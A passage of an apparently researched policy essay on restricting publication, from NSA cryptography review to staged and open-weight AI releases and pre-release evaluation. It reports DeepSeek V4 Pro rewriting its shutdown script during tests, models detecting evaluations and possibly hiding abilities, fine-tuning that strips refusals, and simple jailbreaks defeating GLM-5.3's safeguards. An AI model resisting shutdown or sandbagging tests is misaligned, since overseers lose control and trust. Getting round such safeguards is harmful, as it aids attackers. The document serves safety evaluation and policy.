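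In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the engineering society IEEE that papers at its coming symposium might violate export law, which covered technical information as well as equipment. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials have applied such rules even to open meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might hear the talks. The IEEE held the symposium anyway, and some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the students would not face legal trouble without their universities' support. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

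That October the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. In April 1978 the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret, under threat of prison. A group of inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a device that scrambled voices. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government withdrew them within months.

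Another dispute followed in 1980, when the NSA sought to fund mathematical research that scientists had proposed to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. Researchers worried that NSA money would give the NSA control over publication. Landau recalls in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the story made the front page of *The New York Times*.

### The voluntary review of 1981

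Inman wanted legal power to stop harmful papers, but he also agreed to talk to the universities. The American Council on Education convened a Public Cryptography Study Group, which in February 1981 proposed a voluntary trial of prepublication review. *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) presented its recommendations to computer scientists. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA, and the agency would reply promptly and explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed. A small advisory committee could review disagreements, after which the author would still be free to publish.

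Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He thought the restraints were unnecessary and would damage research well beyond cryptography, since the same mathematics appears throughout computer science. Companies and citizens also needed good encryption to protect their data. In his view, the agency should do its job by staying ahead of outside researchers.

Some authors did submit papers, and the agency objected to only a few. It could do little to enforce its objections. In 1989, for example, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on fast encryption software. Xerox apparently complied, but a reviewer passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. A conference published the paper the following year.

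By then the voluntary system mattered little. Researchers outside the United States had never agreed to it, conferences on cryptography were flourishing, and businesses wanted encryption. The agency was also an awkward reviewer because it often could not explain an objection without revealing what it knew, and authors had reason to suspect it wanted weaker public codes so it could keep reading messages.

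### Source code as speech

In the 1990s the government still required a license to publish encryption programs online, because foreigners could download them. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish one he had written. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the license requirement violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place, so the ruling is not a binding precedent.

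Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In his case, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. That ruling stands. The court added that national security could still justify restrictions, and it sent the case back to the trial court because the rules had changed.

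Courts have not settled whether this protection extends to model weights. Publishing weights conveys information, and researchers study them to learn how models work. But unlike source code, which people write for others to read, weights are numbers produced by training, and nobody can read an argument in them. Even if courts treat weights as speech, they might allow a rule aimed at what the weights do. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs on roughly that reasoning, although it accepted that the program was speech. Export controls on weights would face the same uncertainty. An agreement among private developers would mostly avoid it, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

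### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The NSA is again reviewing cryptographic research, this time research produced by AI models. On December 2, 2026, the agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The next day, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it.

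VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken the encryption in common use, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that on December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

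OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies told the government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They announced no pause, but they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027.

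The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had objected to any slowdown a day earlier. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to fix their systems. But she distinguishes delaying publication from delaying discovery, and doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she is not neutral. Still, the joint statement supports her doubt, since two companies had independently found weaknesses within months.

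By announcing that weaknesses exist, the companies have given attackers a reason to look for them. Complete silence would have been worse, because the organizations that need to replace their encryption would have had no reason to hurry. The arrangement gives these organizations time only until someone else's model, perhaps an open-weight one, can find the same weaknesses.

### The clauses, and what held them together

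| Clause | Breit's committee, 1940 | NSA review, 1981 | Cryptography findings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | American papers on fission, later other military subjects | Unclassified papers on cryptography | Weaknesses found with unreleased models |
| Test | Physicists judge the paper useful for war | The NSA sees a danger to national security | Not public |
| Decision-maker | The editor, on the committee's advice | The author, after hearing from the NSA | The companies, consulting the government |
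| Conditions | Private circulation and credit later | The NSA explains its objection where it can | Restricted access and new safeguards |
| Timing | Until the danger passes | Before publication | No date for releasing the methods |
| Enforcement | Editors decline to print | None | None announced |

A secrecy agreement is easier to negotiate when few groups are involved, but small numbers don't give anyone a reason to join. The 1939 attempt failed because one laboratory refused, even though only two were doing the key experiment. The 1940 agreement depended on more groups than that, so small numbers alone don't explain why it held.

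The war gave physicists that reason. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. By June 1940 France was collapsing and the other main groups had already stopped publishing, so American physicists no longer risked losing credit to physicists in Paris. This time the request also came from an established scientific body and covered only one country's journals.

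Cryptographers in the 1980s shared no comparable enemy with the NSA, and many saw the agency itself as the threat. Developers of open-weight models also lack a common enemy. The leading ones are competing Chinese and American companies whose governments are rivals. They might unite against a danger that threatened both countries equally, such as an engineered pandemic, but no event has yet alarmed them as the fall of France alarmed nuclear physicists.

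Even without the war, Breit would have had the advantage of needing to persuade only a few editors, because physicists had few other ways to reach their colleagues. Hosting platforms are the nearest equivalent for model weights, but a developer they turn away can still put the files on its own website.

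## Staged release of AI models, from GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

An AI developer can do two things that physicists and journal editors could not: let people use a model without giving them a copy, and publish a weak version before a strong one. OpenAI tried the second in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it.

### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes on about eight million web pages. On February 14, 2019, it described all four but published only the smallest, with 124 million weights. It worried that people would use the largest to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. It published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million on August 20, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, on November 5.

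The gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to watch for misuse and outsiders time to study the versions already public. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what they learned. OpenAI found people discussing misuse on public forums but no evidence that anyone had carried it out. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized the largest version's text about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

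Finding no misuse on public forums was weak evidence, since a competent propagandist would not advertise it there. OpenAI also relied on a Cornell study in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The largest version averaged 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the largest. This was an early case of the moving baseline, because OpenAI had itself published the smaller version eleven weeks earlier.

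By November the largest version was no longer exclusive. On August 22 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, had published their own model of the same size, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. They argued that people with worse intentions could do the same, and that researchers needed a copy to prepare. Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, had announced a similar plan in June but dropped it after talking to OpenAI and others, because he wanted to give a norm of caution a chance. His restraint made no difference once Gokaslan and Cohen decided to publish, an example of the unilateralist's curse. OpenAI kept to its schedule, partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

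Many researchers disliked the staged release. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its model, spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing the work. Hugh Zhang argued in the online magazine *The Gradient* that people would learn to distrust text, just as the spread of Photoshop had taught them to distrust photographs. The critics were mostly right about the size of the danger. Nobody has linked GPT-2 to any serious harm, before or after its full release in November. GPT-2 was therefore a low-stakes way to practise staged release, but it couldn't show whether staging prevents harm, since there was probably very little harm to prevent.

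### Degrees of access

Irene Solaiman, who led the work on GPT-2's release, later joined Hugging Face. Her 2023 paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* arranges developers' options from closed to open. At the closed end, a developer keeps the model to itself, as DeepMind did with its language model Gopher. The developer can also release the model in stages, host it on a website, or offer an API, which lets other people's programs send it requests. A more open option is to let people download the weights. At the open end, the developer also publishes the training data and code, as the volunteer group EleutherAI did with GPT-J. Each step lets outsiders examine more of the model and gives the developer less control over what they do with it.

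Toby Shevlane, who had earlier compared AI with computer security, argued for the controlled part of that scale in *Structured Access* (2022). He wanted developers to keep the model and let people use it only through a service the developer controls. A hosted service lets the developer restrict harmful uses and stop users from modifying the model to get around the restrictions. OpenAI had already done this in 2020, when it offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through an API. It cited the risk of misuse and its wish to earn money from the model. It published no further open-weight language model until gpt-oss in 2025.

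Meta tried a compromise between a hosted service and open publication. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first Llama models to researchers, approving applications case by case. About a week later someone posted the files on the forum 4chan, and they spread. Meta continued to vet applicants and asked websites to take copies down, but anyone who wanted the weights could get them. In July it published Llama 2 for general download.

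A gated download fails if a single recipient leaks the file. Suppose 1,000 people receive the weights and each has an independent 0.1% chance of passing them on. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A developer that wants outsiders to test a model before release should therefore let them use it on machines the developer controls, or give the weights to very few of them.

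### Early attempts at a shared norm

GPT-2 started a discussion about whether the whole field should have publication rules. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies, took up the question and published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in 2021. *Managing the Risks* recommended that authors discuss the possible harms of their work, that laboratories consider those harms early in a project, and that conferences review risky papers separately. But it didn't specify when a model should be withheld or who should decide, so a developer could follow every recommendation and still release any model.

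Conferences had already begun to act. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work. A year later it replaced the requirement with questions in a longer checklist. ICML, another large conference, has since required impact statements but provides a standard sentence for authors who see nothing in particular to mention. These measures may have made some researchers think harder about impact, but they had little chance of governing powerful models, because developers began announcing those on their own websites without waiting for a conference to accept a paper.

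The Partnership's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a draft from October 2023, was closer to a release policy. It sorted models by capability and planned release method. Developers of the most capable models were to start with staged release and restricted access, and to consider open release after showing they could manage the risks. The guidance was voluntary. In July 2024 Meta, a founding member of the Partnership, published the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it called the first open model at the frontier. Meta had done its own safety tests, but it released the weights the same day it announced the model.

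### GLM-5.3

Two years later, a Chinese developer voluntarily delayed releasing a model's weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and promised to publish the weights in two weeks, after testing the model and strengthening its safeguards. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was taking "a staged approach to release" because the model's skills could help attackers as well as defenders. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights. Concordia later worked with Z.ai to write the framework by Tse and colleagues.

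GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practice. Even so, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the surprise was the model's skill at the next step, turning a flaw into a working attack.

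Z.ai's own scores support this reading. On CyberGym, which tests finding and triggering software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in building an attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4%. The strongest open-weight rival at the time, Kimi K3, scored 80.0% on CyberGym and 32.2% on ExploitBench. So GLM-5.3 was only slightly better than existing open models at finding and triggering flaws, but much better at building attacks. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organizations could use, was still well ahead on ExploitBench at 78.0%.

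*GLM-5.3* (2026), a post by the Italian technology company noze, points out that the CyberGym benchmark tests whether a model, given a known bug, can produce an input that triggers it. The scores are easy to misread as a measure of how well a model discovers new flaws, which is a different and usually harder task.

Accounts of who could use GLM-5.3 during the two weeks seem to conflict. Some reports described a limited release to trusted partners, but SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) described it as available through Z.ai's ordinary subscription service on the first day. These accounts could both be true, since Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai meant to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Anyone with a subscription, which started at $18 a month, could use the other functions, but the public could not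 yet download the weights.

Z.ai also presented the launch as a service to defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote in a post quoted by Axios. It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and opened a public register of flaws found using its models. On August 18, noze counted 2,436 entries across 269 projects. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), the flaws had been verified, and its partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin and Venustech.

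The model had help finding the flaws. One company, Clouditera Security, had submitted 1,364 of the entries (56%), and the two universities had submitted another 537. Axios credits the discoveries to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so earlier models may have found some of them. Reports also disagree about severity. According to noze, the register lists 1,097 flaws as critical or high, while SiliconANGLE describes about half of all the flaws as medium or worse.

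Z.ai released the weights as promised, though sources disagree on the date. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), from a German site for IT professionals, dates the release to August 28, two weeks after the announcement, while noze's *GLM-5.3* gives August 25. The license lets people use, modify, redistribute and sell the model, with one exception. A business that offers the model to others as a service and has revenue, including its affiliates', of more than $10 billion in any twelve months must pass a security review before using it commercially. Z.ai conducts the review and decides what it covers.

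Reviewing companies that host the model could be a useful safeguard, because a host can still screen requests and ban users. But the threshold for review depends on revenue instead of risk. It covers the giant cloud companies, which already have security teams and reputations to protect, and exempts small hosts, even those with no safeguards. The review also does nothing about a criminal who runs the model privately. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai published the same week, has the ordinary MIT license, which doesn't require a review. By September 2, people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the larger model.

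Described by the six clauses, the two releases have more in common than the seven years between them would suggest.

| Clause | GPT-2, 2019 | GLM-5.3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Four sizes of one text generator | The large model |
| Test | No strong evidence that people had misused the smaller sizes | Not public |
| Decision-maker | OpenAI | Z.ai |
| Conditions | Outside researchers study misuse; OpenAI supplies a detector | Security partners test the model; the largest hosting businesses need a review |
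| Timing | Nine months, with larger versions in turn | About two weeks, with hosted access first |
| Enforcement | None | The license, against large hosts only |

OpenAI's method of publishing smaller versions first would not have worked well for GLM-5.3. It is informative when the danger grows gradually with size, but GLM-5.3 is the same size as GLM-5.2. Watching how people misused GLM-5.2 would have revealed little about a skill that is much stronger in GLM-5.3.

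### Tests of the released model

A month after the weights came out, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that the model could build complete attacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The paper concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious users could do, and that defenders could benefit too.

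Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so one would expect it to stress the risks, but others have confirmed the capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October the security firm Irregular ran it through 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 still performed worse than the leading closed models.

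The finding about safeguards matters more for judging the delay. Baptista and Chen list the protections that Z.ai had announced: a system to screen risky requests, another to monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. If simple techniques defeat it most of the time, two weeks of strengthening did not produce a safeguard that holds after release. The work may still have improved the refusal training, but Z.ai has published no comparison. The model card describes the benchmark settings in detail but contains no results from the safety evaluation. KIberblick concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved.

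KIberblick also sees less risk from attackers, because the model has 753 billion weights and even the most heavily compressed copy takes up 217 gigabytes. It argues that anyone with the hardware to run the model could already have paid for a hosted one. That is a fair point about cost, but a criminal who uses a hosted service risks losing the account and leaving records with the company. Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle. KIberblick calculates that a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 can just about load a moderately compressed version, and Hugging Face soon listed dozens of compressed copies.

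### What two weeks could achieve

The register contains little evidence that Z.ai used the delay to get flaws fixed on a large scale before attackers had the model. On August 18, Z.ai had made 53 of the 2,436 flaws public and was keeping the other 2,383 secret. Some of the secret flaws may already have had patches, since a finder can withhold details after a repair, so 53 is not a count of fixes. But under the usual 90-day period, vendors who learned of a flaw on launch day would have had until November 12 to fix it, and the weights came out at least 76 days before that.

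Anthropic has better figures on how quickly flaws are patched. It uses its models to look for flaws in open-source software and keeps a count on a public page (Anthropic, 2026). By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 629. A copy of the same page on a mailing list of Openwall (2026), a security project, gives 1,596 reports and 97 patches as of May 22. That is 532 more patches in 164 days, or a little over three a day. At that rate, two weeks would produce about 45 patches, and patching Z.ai's 2,383 secret flaws would take about two years.

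The comparison is rough because patches speed up as reports accumulate, maintainers may fix flaws without telling Anthropic, and the two companies reported flaws in different projects. Large, well-staffed projects are also much faster. TechSpot (2026) reports that version 7.2 of Linux, the operating-system core that runs most servers, fixed more than 1,500 catalogued flaws, about three times the usual number before AI tools arrived. A new version appears every nine or ten weeks, so this averages over 300 fixes every two weeks. However, most of the flaws were minor or in obsolete parts of the code, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May.

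Searching for more flaws would not help much, because people cannot keep up with those the models already find. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, of which about 94% were real. In a 2025 experiment with older models, described by noze, researchers got 759 crashes but only nine confirmed new flaws. False alarms have become much rarer, but somebody still has to check each report, write a patch and persuade users to install it. A developer that wants its delay to be useful should pay for some of that work, not just send more reports.

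Defenders had more than two weeks to prepare for models of this kind. Anthropic had given selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview more than four months before Z.ai published its weights, and Fasano and colleagues report that those organizations used it to find over 10,000 flaws. Their head start came from the lag between closed and open models, and Z.ai's delay extended it by two weeks at most. Z.ai's offer to open-source maintainers may have reached defenders outside that group, which would be a benefit even if few patches were ready by August 28.

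A developer could make the next delay easier to judge by saying in advance what it should accomplish. For example, it could choose the 50 programs that most other software depends on, use the model to search them for flaws, and report how many of the serious ones have patches when the delay ends. It could then run the model again on the repaired programs. If the model still finds serious flaws in most of them, attackers will too. The developer could do all this without revealing any unfixed flaws. Anthropic already publishes a hash of each finding, so outsiders can later check the details against it.

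Z.ai would also have had to be willing to postpone the release past the date it had set. It announced the two-week wait before it had finished the evaluation and never said what result would have made it wait longer. A fixed period protects users from endless postponement, as Ngo wanted, but if no result can change the date, the evaluation does not determine whether the weights are released.

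## Whether a dangerous model can be recognised before its weights are published

A developer willing to postpone a release still needs test results it can act on. The usual pre-launch tests are poorly suited to open weights because they measure the model as the developer made it, and anyone who downloads the weights can change the model.

### Why ordinary tests understate the risk

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated a model's danger by reporting how frequently it refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that determined attackers can remove the refusals and train the model further. Their study of OpenAI's gpt-oss shows how much ability refusals can hide. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while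 a copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do well at biology beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

A closed developer can reasonably test its model with the safeguards on, since that is the version customers use. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues want evaluators to measure what a well-resourced user could make the model do by fine-tuning it. They conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one, because users can make it more capable after the evaluation.

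Evaluators also need more access than they usually get. If they can only send requests and read the answers, they can't find out what the model would do after someone modified it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* therefore recommends full-access audits, in which the auditors work with the weights themselves. The institute's researchers consider these audits one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk, along with controlling what goes into the training data.

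### Testing DeepSeek with and without extra safeguards

An evaluator can partly judge whether a model is dangerous by testing it with its surrounding safeguards switched off. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) did this for an updated version of V4-Pro that DeepSeek launched on August 13. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and agreed the fee with Concordia AI in advance, but had no say in the tests or findings. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the report covers 36 evaluations: 16 of capabilities, 13 of behavior and 7 of resistance to attack.

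Concordia found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas it tested. But when testers used attacks that adapted to the model's defenses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External safeguards improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, where misuse could kill the most people. But people who download the weights can leave those safeguards out.

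When someone tried to shut the model down, it also rewrote the shutdown script more often without the safeguards, in 40% of the relevant cases rather than 12%. Concordia AI advises caution about these figures because the model often recognized that it was being tested.

Concordia tested the model through an API and did not retrain it, so the results without safeguards show roughly what an unskilled attacker could get, rather than the worst case. The report came out fifteen weeks after the launch, too late to affect it. The independence of the arrangement is worth copying, but a release policy would need the same testing done earlier and with access to the weights.

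### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialized data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and did not release the resulting versions.

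OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions the company wanted to answer. The first, about absolute danger, was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

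In biology, the extra training helped gpt-oss substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so it concluded that gpt-oss was too. But gpt-oss may not have been far below that level, because OpenAI had decided in July to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

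The retrained model was generally better at biology than the three open models OpenAI compared it with, DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. It beat R1 by about three to five points on SecureBio's tests. But OpenAI had not retrained the other models, and an attacker could have improved them too, so this comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added. OpenAI also found that, on most tests, an existing open model performed at or near the level of the ordinary version of gpt-oss without web browsing.

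Extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 security puzzles, but its score on a separate set of professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, neither model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early, which had little to do with security. The model had also never refused these tasks before the extra training, so there was no hidden ability for an attacker to uncover.

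OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to publish. This is a real example of a test clause in use, because the company stated its questions and a bad answer would have given it reason to withhold the weights. But in hacking, the team compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it did not measure how much the release added beyond what other open models could already do. OpenAI also designed, ran and judged the test of a product it wanted to release.

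### How much testing to require

Few organizations can spend millions of dollars attacking their own model, and asking this of everyone who uploads one to Hugging Face would make no sense. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss risks particular to open ones. It proposes four practices for "proportional evaluation", which would scale testing to the model's capability.

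A review of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 found that only one met all four practices and most met none. So the gpt-oss study was an exception, and a policy that required similar tests would change what nearly every developer does.

If evaluators scale testing to the model, cheap tests could clear most models, and only those near the frontier would need expensive tests. But the cheap tests must be good enough to identify the models that need a closer look. At a minimum, evaluators should run them on a copy of each model that does not refuse requests, because a dangerous model could otherwise pass by declining to answer.

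Automated benchmarks can also make a model look better or worse than it is in practice. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmarks favor tasks that are short, precisely defined and easy to grade automatically. They instead asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store, which it did with one avoidable human intervention. A few long, realistic tasks like this could usefully supplement benchmarks before a release, though each takes much more work to judge than an automated test.

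### What a passed test means

Tests can give good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one may only mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger's testimony to Canadian legislators about current tests of AI systems: "They cannot show that it is safe." Zhang adds that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction.

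Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that open-weight models carry an internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and that its strength varies predictably with model size. A model could therefore hide an ability during testing and use it later. Auditors with full access have some protection, since they can look for the signal inside the model instead of relying on its answers.

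A policy that demanded proof of safety would therefore block every capable model. A more workable policy would require developers to make a serious, specified attempt to find danger and to withhold the weights if they found it. They would need to specify the attacker they were testing for, because how dangerous a model is can depend on who uses it. Zhang proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would fix these before testing, much as medical researchers register how they will analyze a trial before they see the results. That would stop a developer from deciding afterwards that only a weaker attacker was realistic.

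Nobody yet knows how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behavior under realistic tampering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that evaluators must consider malicious fine-tuning, but lists this estimate as an unsolved problem. Evaluation would be easier if developers could build models that stayed safe after modification.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

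A model first learns from a huge collection of text, including any dangerous material in it. Developers add most of its internal safeguards afterwards, by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Further training can undo the refusals without removing the knowledge. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (November 2025) listed no tamper-resistant safeguards in the open weights of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick or xAI's Grok 1.

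In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed documents from the training data that might teach knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

A simple filter flagged documents containing at least two words or phrases from a list of suspicious terms. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main training collection. In a gentler version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and allowed harmless ones back in. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for the whole training run.

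The team measured the result with multiple-choice questions about biology that could help an attacker. One question was about which mutations appeared when H5N1 became transmissible through the air in mammals, the sort of detail NSABB had wanted Fouchier to leave out. On a version of the test that hid the alternative answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

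The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, but the models resisted through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, had generally failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the other safeguards tested in the same experiment.

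This is the best evidence that a safeguard can survive publication, but the models were tiny compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the questions tested knowledge of facts, which is only part of what a weapon-maker needs. The attacks took about 17 hours on two specialized chips, far less than the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, and answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. A different safeguard, applied after training, made models worse at using such passages. Combining it with filtering helped, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues note that people who can find the passage could also read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring if the model can explain the passage and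 apply it to a problem the reader could not solve.

OpenAI's experience suggests that removing half the data on a subject does not stop a model from learning it. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The two did about equally well on biology. A fact that appears in many documents will probably survive the loss of half of them, so a developer has to remove nearly all the relevant material and accept losing some harmless biology with it.

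### Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills

Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology because the dangerous skill is so close to a useful one. A programmer who can find and fix software flaws already knows much of what an attacker needs. Moonshot met this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising as training continued. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among its training exercises.

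Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then measured the difference on an internal test that gave the model three attempts to build a working attack on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as Linux. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for four models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
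| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the model's improvement over Kimi K3. The danger to anyone whose software the model can attack therefore fell only slightly.

Moonshot had a narrower aim, according to AsiaOne: it did not want its published weights to push forward the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". It succeeded, since the unfiltered model would have beaten DeepSeek's and the released one did not. But its rule is a marginal-risk test, with the usual weakness that each release moves the baseline. If another developer publishes a model that scores 91%, Moonshot could release its unfiltered version under the same rule.

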